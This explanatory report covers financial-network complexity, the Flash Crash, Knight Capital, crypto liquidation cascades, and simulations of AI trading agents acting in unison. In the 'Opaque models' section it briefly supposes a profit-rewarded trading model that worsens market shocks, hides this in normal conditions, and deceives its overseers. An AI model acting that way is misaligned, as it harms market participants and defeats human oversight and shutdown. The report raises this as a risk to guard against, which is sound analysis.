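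Hemenway and Khanna proved that finding the maximum number of failures that a shock of a given size can cause is NP-hard, even in networks with no loops of ownership. Under stronger assumptions, no fast method can reliably approximate that number. They note that these results don't address how likely the worst shock is.

They also show that bad data can matter a lot. If investors outside the network hold only 5% of each institution, the effect of a small change in one cross-holding on market values can be amplified up to 20 times, and they construct networks where it is amplified nearly ten times. Capping how much of one another the institutions may own would greatly reduce this amplification.

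### Who pays whom after a crash

After a shock, somebody has to work out how much each bank can pay. A bank that can't pay in full pays a fraction of what it owes, called its recovery rate, and that fraction depends on what other banks pay it. For ordinary debts, a fast method for finding all the rates has existed since 2001. Credit default swaps (CDSs) make the problem much harder. A CDS pays its holder when a third party, such as another bank, defaults, and the payment is larger when that party's recovery rate is lower.

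A case with two banks shows how this can go wrong. Bank A owes 1 to Bank B, and B owes 1 to an outside lender. B's only asset is the debt from A, and A's only asset is a credit default swap (CDS) that pays 1 if B pays nothing. If B pays nothing, the CDS pays A, A pays B, and B can pay its lender. If B pays in full, the CDS pays nothing, so A can't pay B, and B can't pay its lender. When banks can pay in part, it is consistent for each to pay half. But if a bankruptcy uses up all of a bank's assets, no consistent answer exists.

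Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* that when bankruptcy destroys some value, telling large networks of this kind that have an exact solution from those without even an approximate one is NP-complete. That puts the problem among the hardest whose answers are quick to check. When bankruptcy destroys nothing, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally fast method for finding it. Working out only which banks default isn't easy either.

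These hardness results originally applied only to very small errors. Researchers measure the error by comparing each bank's proposed recovery rate with the rate that the other banks' payments imply for it. *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2023) proved that the problem is hard for errors up to about 5 percentage points. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) proved hardness up to about 10 points, using a somewhat different definition of an approximate answer. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026), a preprint, raises this to about 25 points and gives a simple, fast method that works for errors above about 28. If the preprint is right, the only answers that a fast method can guarantee for every network are too crude to be much use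 in a crisis.

### Why hardness may not matter in practice

Arora and colleagues assume that detection is hard in random cases, not just in the worst ones, as Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* points out. It therefore doesn't answer their argument to say that NP-hard problems can have many easy cases and that real financial networks may be among them. One NP-hard problem with easy cases is finding the shortest route through a list of places. In 2006, researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

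Regulators can also change the network to make it easier to solve. Schuldenzucker and colleagues traced the difficulty to "naked" CDSs, which the holder buys without having lent to the party the CDS covers. (Bank A's CDS is naked because A has lent nothing to B.) Without naked CDSs, a simple method finds approximate solutions quickly. Ioannidis and colleagues found a fast exact method for networks where regulators ban naked CDSs and also route all CDSs through a strong central institution. If regulators require only the central institution, approximate solutions are still hard to find. Banning naked CDSs would be a big change, since most CDSs are thought to be naked.

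A regulator who can require bigger financial cushions can sometimes prevent a cascade without knowing exactly how many institutions would fail. In Hemenway and Khanna's model, an analyst can quickly calculate the most value each institution could lose from a shock of a given total size before any institution fails. If every institution's cushion is bigger than that loss, none fails and no cascade can start. The check can't distinguish a network where one institution might fail from one where hundreds might, and bigger cushions cost money.

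These hardness results matter mainly for stress tests before a crisis and for working out payments afterwards. They don't address stopping the system, which an exchange can do by suspending trading, without calculating any recovery rates. But the debts and swaps remain after a halt, much as heat remained after the reactor shut down at Three Mile Island, and the halt doesn't settle who can pay whom.

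### Opaque models

Trained models are harder to explain than the equipment in Perrow's power plants. Engineers can inspect every internal value of a neural network and still not know why it produced a particular output. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) considered what would happen if such networks chose and carried out trades. He recalled an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. In the same way, a tiny change in prices might flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Staff would find it very hard to tell whether the model had made an error or detected something real.

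People can take longer to halt an opaque model because they hesitate to stop one that might be right. Software that produces simplified explanations may not help much. Hall points out that one explanation can fit several subtly different models, and that a model may not behave as described.

But people are opaque too. Hall notes that we predict people's behaviour by knowing how they react, without tracking their synapses. Trading desks have long managed people this way, with loss limits and a manager who can send someone home. Hall wants equivalent controls for trading models, namely built-in loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch, none of which requires anyone to interpret the network. He was discussing possible future systems. He understood that firms were using deep learning to find trading signals, then putting those signals into more predictable programs.

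A model is harder to control if its behaviour changes just when it matters. Hall suggests that a model rewarded only for profit might learn to make money by worsening a market shock, and show no sign of this on ordinary days. It might also learn to deceive its overseers. They then couldn't rely on its past behaviour, or on any stop that requires the model to obey an instruction. An exchange could still block its trades by refusing its buy and sell orders.

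### Monitoring against simple rules

In December 2025, members of the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee and staff published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven existing features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. The first is that AI is difficult to monitor. Developers may not have an accurate overview of their own systems, users may not be able to tell whether an agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may not be able to check whether it complies with the rules.

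Cecchetti and colleagues ranked the eleven features by how many of five sources of systemic risk, such as heavy borrowing or reliance on a few suppliers, each one affects. They expressly left aside how severe the risks are, so the ranking is a limited guide to the features' importance. The report's summary, which began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, nevertheless describes the list as being in order of importance. Monitoring difficulty affects all five sources. The inscrutability of AI models, which they treat as a separate feature, comes last because it affects only one.

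Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued against responding to complexity with more elaborate oversight. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), he and Vasileios Madouros observe that a dog can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving the equations of the frisbee's flight. The international Basel rules for banks, by contrast, had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600 by 2010. Detailed rules need many estimates, and where data on crises are scarce, errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of the detail.

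Haldane and Madouros tested this on about 100 large banks. The official capital ratio weights each asset by its estimated risk. The simpler ratio of capital to total assets better distinguished the banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived. This evidence comes from a single crisis, and a rule that ignores risk gives banks a reason to buy riskier assets. The Basel rules now use both ratios.

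The two positions are closer than they look. In a later policy note, Cecchetti and colleagues write that recalibrating existing tools is probably enough to keep the financial system resilient, that requirements should stay as simple as possible, and that authorities may need to apply circuit breakers more widely. A circuit breaker can react to a falling price without anyone monitoring the models behind the fall. It would miss a credit model that wrongly rejects applicants, because those rejections don't move a market price.

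## Trading cascades from start to stop

At 2:45:28 pm on 6 May 2010, as American share prices plunged, software at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling when trading resumed, although investigators needed almost five months to explain the plunge. Two years later, a faulty program at a large broker traded for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. In 2025, a crypto crash ended mainly because there was little left to sell. Records of these cases often give times to the minute or second, so they show how long a stop takes in practice.

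### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share markets, investigated the crash together. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, begins with investors already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the electronic platform of the exchange company CME Group.

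The fund company's execution program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. If volume tripled, its target would triple too. This makes sense when high volume means there are many willing buyers.

High-frequency traders bought from the program at first, but they rarely hold positions for long, so they soon sold, often to one another. This trading made up much of the volume. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

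By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had about 40,000 to sell. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

CME's software then paused trading. According to Senate testimony by the company's chairman, Duffy (2010), the sale of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a given level. Executing one can push the price low enough to trigger the next, so the software pauses trading if executing stop orders would move the price beyond a set limit, which was 6 points.

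During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the contract with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 pm it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in saying so, but SEC and CFTC (2010) slides for a public meeting also date the rebound to the pause. The timing of the fund company's sales supports this explanation too, because its program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, while prices were rising. So the pause ended the plunge even though it didn't remove the trigger and no one at the exchange knew what the trigger was. This is a single case, though, and buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway.

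### Why a faulty program was not needed

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. The paper found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before, although the rapid trading makes them look like culprits. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

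The fast programs were probably working as their owners intended. They could keep a market going when buyers and sellers arrived a few seconds apart, but not when a huge seller arrived and buyers stayed away. A firm looking for a malfunction in its own program might have found nothing to switch off. The study isn't fully independent of the official account, because some of its authors had worked at the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

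Analysts also disagree about the trigger. The market data company Nanex argued that the fund company's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders waited for a buyer and the other half took whatever price was available. In 2015, American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that day that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market on various days, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed. The pause worked without anyone having to settle these disagreements.

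### The shares that kept falling

In the second stage of the crash, the prices of many individual shares and funds kept falling after futures prices began to recover. Automated systems at many trading firms had paused because of the extreme price moves, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but the pauses also took buyers out of the market.

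The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in individual stocks, but when it did so, orders moved to other exchanges that had not slowed down and had fewer buyers. CME Group found that Procter & Gamble, which had been trading at about $60, fell to a low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 pm. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been worth about $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market had reopened.

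Some market makers met their obligation to offer a price by posting bids of a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the other buyers left, those bids were the best available, so Accenture shares sold for a penny even though the company had not become worthless.

Unlike the E-mini, the shares traded in many places, so a pause at one exchange could shift the selling to another. A blunt control such as a pause works much better when it applies everywhere the shares trade.

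After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC first counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. The joint report later put the number above 300, with more than 20,000 trades at such prices. The 60% cutoff was arbitrary. Someone who sold Accenture for a penny got the shares back, but someone who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37, about a third below its earlier price, did not.

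Many people noticed the fall within minutes, since prices were on every trader's screen, but no person decided to make the five-second pause. Afterwards, people at trading firms decided whether to trade again, and people at the exchanges decided which trades to cancel.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the installation.

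According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the missed server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the function. Knight's new code in 2012 reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with this setting reached the eighth server, the server began sending orders to the market, and nothing stopped it when the customers' orders were complete.

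Warnings arrived before any damage. From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, each mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Over about the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

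Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so staff had to know it from memory, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell which system was responsible.

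Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The fault was in the previous version, so this normally sensible response to a bad update caused Power Peg to begin processing orders on those servers too.

Disconnecting the router would have worked whichever diagnosis was correct. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for responding to a serious incident, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC's order does not explain how Knight finally stopped the router.

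Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading, though the final sum also depended on the prices at which it sold the shares. The firm survived only because outside investors put in $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a rival the next year. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so much less of the trading was reversed than after the Flash Crash. The SEC (2013) also fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Brokers had been required to comply with that rule for about a year when the router failed.

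Knight had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether other systems could send faulty orders.

Knight's was a runaway failure at one firm, not strictly a cascade. Its trading did move market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. But there was no general chain of selling, and the trouble ended once Knight's orders did, which makes the case an unusually clear test of a firm's internal controls. It fits the weak form of the claim well, because people could stop the system, but only after it had nearly destroyed the company. Most of the delay came after staff had noticed that something was wrong.

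### Crypto liquidations, 10–11 October 2025

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. A trader puts down a deposit, called margin, and takes a much larger position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a position that would be worth nothing if the price fell by roughly 10%. The exchange tries to close such a position before the deposit runs out, which is called liquidation. Closing the position means selling, so liquidations can turn into a fire sale.

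If liquidations fail to cover the losses, an exchange may turn to auto-deleveraging. It closes the profitable positions of traders who bet on falling prices, so that it owes them no further gains. A traditional lender might pursue a customer for the missing money, but that is often impossible when customers hold their own crypto assets. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the exchange therefore needs a rule it can carry out immediately.

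On 10 October 2025, a surprise announcement of American tariffs on Chinese imports started a crash in which exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) takes that figure from a consultancy. The figure is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At ten times leverage, traders would need only $1.9 billion of deposits to hold $19 billion of positions.

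The most detailed timeline comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC, the end of the steepest hour of price falls. Over the next 15.7 hours, $733 million of forced sales reached Hyperliquid's order book, 88% of them in the first 30 minutes. The cascade began late on a Friday afternoon in New York, after the stock market had closed, and before dawn on Saturday in Singapore, where a trader could have lost a position before waking up.

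Nobody could pause the whole market, because the same coins trade on many exchanges around the world, each with its own rules, and no authority covers them all. The exchange Hyperliquid had a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19, Hyperliquid force-closed $641 million of positions, and the backstop took $576 million of them. Over the whole episode, the backstop took 63% of the force-closed positions.

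Between 21:16 and 21:21, Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging to close many accounts partly or completely. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total at about $2.05 billion. An early wave hit mostly small coins, including Fartcoin, and a later, larger wave hit mostly Bitcoin, Ether and other big coins. The rule protected the exchange partly by taking positions away from customers who had done nothing wrong. A trader who had bet against one coin to offset the risk of owning another could lose that protection during the crash.

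### Did the crypto crash feed on itself?

Garcia Seuma used the same records to estimate the branching ratio. In the worst half-hour, each 1% fall in price forced about $59 million of sales, which lowered the price by about another 0.2%. That gives a ratio of about 0.2, and a second calculation gives about 0.12, both far below the threshold of 1. By these estimates, the tariff news and a sudden shortage of buyers caused most of the fall, and the chain reaction added fairly little.

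There are two good reasons not to apply that conclusion to the whole market. The second calculation compares all the forced sales with those in the first 30 minutes, which it treats as the initial shock, so any chain reaction within that half-hour counts as part of the cause. He also points out that the backstop held down the ratio he was trying to measure.

The biggest gap is that both estimates cover a single exchange, while forced sales elsewhere moved the same prices. The effects add up, as with the funds in the fire sale. If five similar exchanges each contributed 0.2, the ratio for the whole market would be 1. Garcia Seuma accepts that the wider market may have amplified the crash even if Hyperliquid didn't. The paper is also a single-author preprint.

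Better data on the other exchanges may be hard to get. Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes detailed records of individual liquidations. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* cites reports that Binance was among the exchanges that used auto-deleveraging. Binance later reimbursed customers $283 million.

The crash also gave little evidence that a rising branching ratio could serve as an alarm. Filimonov and Sornette's estimate had jumped during the Flash Crash, but a similar estimate for Hyperliquid fell from about 0.56 to 0.28 as heavy selling began. The estimate's level in calm markets is unreliable, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact values. Across seven crypto crashes since 2022, Garcia Seuma found that neither the amount of borrowing beforehand nor the fragility of the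 order book predicted how severe the crash would be.

By the end, the value of open contracts in the major coins on Hyperliquid had dropped by 45% to 70%, leaving traders with far fewer positions to liquidate. The backstop and auto-deleveraging helped keep the exchange solvent, but in the market as a whole, the cascade ended mostly because so many positions had already been closed. The end of a cascade is therefore not evidence that anybody controlled it.

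### False posts

At 1:07 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1% within about three minutes, a loss of around $136 billion in market value. Agency staff said the account had been hacked, and the White House said the president was fine. Prices had recovered by about 1:13 pm.

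The post affected the market through several routes. Some trading programs scan news and social media for words such as "explosion" and can sell before a person has finished reading. Human traders read the post too, and anyone who trusted the agency could have made the same trade. Other programs follow only prices, so they could have joined the selling without access to Twitter. Nobody has established how much each route contributed, so it would be a mistake to blame the whole fall on programs that misread the post.

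The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 began with a television interview. Share prices had dropped sharply after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. That morning, an interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a possible 90-day pause, and Hassett answered that the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10 am, posts on X claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

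An account with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated the claim. The business channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's headline. Each repetition made the claim look better confirmed but added no evidence. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was up 3.4% by about 10:18. The White House called the report fake news, CNBC and Reuters withdrew it, and most of the gain soon disappeared.

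This correction pushed prices down and may have hit crypto traders too. Garcia Seuma's measurements put the start of the steepest hour of that day's crypto crash at 10:17 am New York time, almost exactly when share prices peaked. He links the crash to the tariffs in general and does not examine the headline, so the timing only suggests a connection.

Both corrections worked quickly because the White House knew, and could say with authority, whether there had been an explosion and whether it had announced a tariff pause. A rumour about a bank's hidden losses would be much harder to disprove in ten minutes. Filtering out implausible news would not have been a reliable defence either, because two days after the false headline Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%.

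A correction can bring a price back, but people who sold at the bottom do not get their shares back. These trades happened at the going market price, unlike the one-cent trades in Accenture, so exchanges had no obvious error that would justify canceling them.

### AI agents in 2026

No documented case from 2026 shows that AI agents caused or worsened a market move, and officials still discuss the danger as a possibility. In June, the Bank of England's Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). In November, her colleague Hall warned that they could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

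That is only moderately reassuring, because public market data would not reveal such an event. The E-mini's public data feed shows prices and quantities but not who placed an order or whether an agent chose it. Kirilenko and colleagues needed confidential account records to study the high-frequency traders. The official report on the Flash Crash took almost five months, and the charges against Sarao took five years. If agents worsened a smaller market move this year, it could easily have gone unnoticed. But banks and funds still give agents little freedom to trade, so one would expect a lack of cases anyway.

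### How long the stops took

The times depend on which event they are measured from. CME's pause came about 13 minutes after the fund company began selling, but only about half a second after the final plunge began. The 13 minutes include a long period when the market absorbed the sales fairly normally and halting trading would have been hard to justify. Knight's 45 minutes become two and a quarter hours if measured from the first warning email.

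None of these cases supports the strong form of the claim. A simple control stopped the fall in futures, a firm eventually stopped its own router, and officials corrected two false reports. Support for the weak form is mixed. Knight stopped its router too late to remain independent, and in the crypto crash most of the forced selling was over before any coordinated human response could have started. In the Flash Crash, the automatic pause came early enough to stop the fall in futures but did not protect every share.

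| Case | Duration | Time to halt | Who or what made the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 36 minutes from the start of the sell program to the near-full recovery of futures | About 13 minutes from the start of the program, or half a second from the final plunge | An automatic five-second pause at CME |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes of unwanted trading | About 45 minutes from the market's opening, or 2¼ hours from the first email | Knight, by a method that the SEC's order does not specify |
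| Hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | About 6 minutes until prices recovered | About 3 minutes until prices turned | Denials by the agency and the White House |
| False tariff headline, 2025 | Roughly half an hour | Minutes, with no trading halt | A White House denial and withdrawals by news outlets |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | 88% of forced sales on Hyperliquid's order book within 30 minutes, the rest over about 15 hours | No market-wide halt | Mostly a lack of positions left to liquidate, helped by exchanges' automatic rules |

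## Whether AI traders act alike under stress

A market can absorb one firm's selling more easily when other firms are doing something else. In the Flash Crash, many firms' systems paused at about the same time, which left so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. Regulators fear that AI could make such events more common. In June, Breeden warned about volatility from AI trading agents that react in unison and suggested that they may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Almost all the evidence on whether they would react in unison comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the kind of AI and the information it receives.

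### Why separate firms might make the same trade

Correlated behaviour means separate systems doing the same thing at the same time because they share data, models or goals. If two firms rent the same language model and give it the same news, they may well get the same advice. Firms with different models can still rely on the same data. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's November assessment considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information.

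Firms can also end up trading alike because they are looking for the same profits. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered very large losses at the same time. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that at least one big fund had sold in a hurry, which moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. These funds kept their programs secret, so they probably arrived at similar holdings without copying one another.

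Traders also respond to what they think others will do. Programs that learn by trial and error may learn to hold back from competing because they all earn more that way, which amounts to collusion even if nobody intended it. A trader who expects others to sell also has a reason to sell first, whatever the asset is worth, and buying models from different suppliers would not change that.

### The advantage of selling first

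Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe the rush to sell as a game among a very large number of investors, some human and some AI. After a shock, each investor either runs, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or stays. The strength of the financial system is θ, and a crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches θ. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. Staying costs c but brings in b if there is no crisis, so an investor who stays gains b − c without a crisis and loses c in one.

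Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of it, and runs if the estimate is below a threshold. An investor whose estimate is right at the threshold can't tell how many others will run, and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, so staying is worth θb − c on average. This is zero at

θ* = c/b.

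If staying costs an investor 1 and brings in 2, the system collapses when its strength is below θ* = 0.5. A system with a strength of 0.4 could survive losing 39% of its investors, but it collapses because nearly all of them run.

AI enters the model through better information, common information and speed. Better information does not change the threshold, because the formula does not include the accuracy of investors' estimates. But it does make behaviour change more abruptly around the threshold. Fewer investors run needlessly from a system just above it, and almost everyone runs from one just below it.

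Common information can remove the single threshold. If all investors also see the same public estimate, and it is accurate enough compared with their private ones, the same system might survive or collapse depending on what investors expect of one another. The public estimate can then lead them all to act the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems are especially prone to this because they have overlapping training data and similar designs.

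To represent speed, they assume that AI investors who try to run always get out, while humans succeed only with probability p. If a share μ of investors are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 if all investors are human, 0.4 if half are AI, and 0.5 if all are AI. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive a shock if all its investors were human but collapse if half were AI. Human investors make the system safer because some are too slow to get out, so their money stays in.

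The game has only one round, and speed appears in it only as a better chance of getting out. So the formula shows how speed could make a crisis more likely, but not how long the crisis would last. Danielsson and Uthemann predict that crises could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, but they base this on a separate argument about how quickly AI analyses a situation and acts. The game also has no bargain hunters who buy from the sellers and no authority that steps in, although the paper recommends several responses, including facilities that start automatically in a crisis. Under the formula, a control that made every exit less likely to succeed would lower the threshold and make the system safer, but the model leaves out any rush to sell before the control starts.

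Two parts of the paper are also in tension. The model gives AI investors the more accurate estimates, but Danielsson and Uthemann later argue that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from the ones in its training data. If so, AI investors might pull out of a sound system or stay in a failing one, and the model's threshold would predict neither well.

### Simulated runs on a fund

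*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts actual AI programs into a similar game. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them decide whether to redeem now or stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise it, so redemptions hurt those who stay.

The payoff from staying also depends on how well the fund's investments do, which the paper again calls θ. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor who expects more than 20 others to redeem should redeem too. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. In between, the better choice depends on what the other investors do.

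Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a score for each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the higher score, and sometimes tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff.

After 500,000 rounds of training, these programs acted almost identically, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. Redeeming is efficient only below 0.5, so the runs between 0.5 and about 0.56 were unnecessary.

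Anand and colleagues then added the possibility of default. The fund's investments, which had earned a certain return, now either paid in full, with probability θ, or paid nothing. The average return was the same as before, so in theory the programs' decisions should not have changed. But the programs now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, even in cases where staying was better no matter what the others did.

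The update rule explains why. Suppose that θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying then earns 1.6 on average, which is also the program's starting score for it. Each default cuts the score by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then switches to redeeming and can learn that staying usually pays well only when it experiments, which it does less and less as training goes on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. The program's redemptions also lower the payoff for any program that still stays.

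Making defaults less severe stopped the programs from redeeming when staying was clearly better. In this version, a failed investment still paid 0.75, and the average return was the same. Slower learning only postponed the problem. A program that kept experimenting would correct itself, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because training costs money. A firm could probably catch this particular fault by testing the program in a game with a known right answer before using it.

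The language-model investors behaved differently. Anand and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 model to decide separately for each of the 30 investors, using the same prompt every time and a setting that minimises randomness. It made the right choice when θ was very low or very high, and default risk made almost no difference. In the middle range, some investors stayed and others redeemed. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. An investor stayed when the model assumed that the others would settle on the best joint outcome, and redeemed when the model treated their choices as a coin toss or planned for the worst.

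So firms that share a model, and even a prompt, do not necessarily make the same trade. This also complicates Danielsson and Uthemann's account of common information. All 30 investors knew θ exactly, and in theory either all or none should have redeemed, but usually only some did. Such partial runs might make it harder for a fund manager to decide how much cash to hold.

When each investor instead received its own noisy estimate of θ, the model consistently predicted in its reasoning that everyone would follow a cut-off rule, much as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. At θ = 0.55, the investors split because their estimates differed, with 16 redeeming and 14 staying.

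The language-model results come from a single model and depend on the prompt's wording. Fewer investors redeemed when the prompt was neutral and did not mention a fund. Each investor also decided only once, without seeing whether others were already leaving. In a real run, people can see others leaving, and that may be what persuades them to leave too.

### More capable models, more similar trades

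Identical copies of one model can disagree. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that whether different models disagree more depends on how capable they are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap and measured how closely the rest matched between each pair of models.

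The remainder matters because it may not cancel out. If each of N traders has a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. In this experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so the total is about 0.011 with ten traders and still 0.010 with a thousand. If the traders were independent, the total with a thousand would be 0.00002.

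Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether they measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes on chatbot answers. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds up, a rule requiring firms to use different suppliers would achieve less than hoped, because each firm would still want the best model it could get.

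The statistics are weaker than they look because the 21 pairs of models aren't independent. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs. Some of the similarity may also be harmless, since the remainder includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, and better models may respond to these more consistently. A weak model that answers erratically will have a low correlation with every other model, but few firms would choose it for its low correlation.

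In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) show that orders from a varied group of traders can also become less varied, because one type of trader may place most of them. They simulated markets with five traders from each of three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a layoff announcement came with explanatory text, traders running on Mistral's models placed orders at 74.7% of their opportunities, compared with 14.0% without the text. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

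In a further study of six new events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion. On average, this shifted 21% of active trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the study with different wording. They do not know why the models responded to the opinions, and did not estimate the effect on price accuracy. Still, a regulator who counted the models installed at each firm could conclude that a market was diverse on a day when most orders came from one family.

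### When the shared information is wrong

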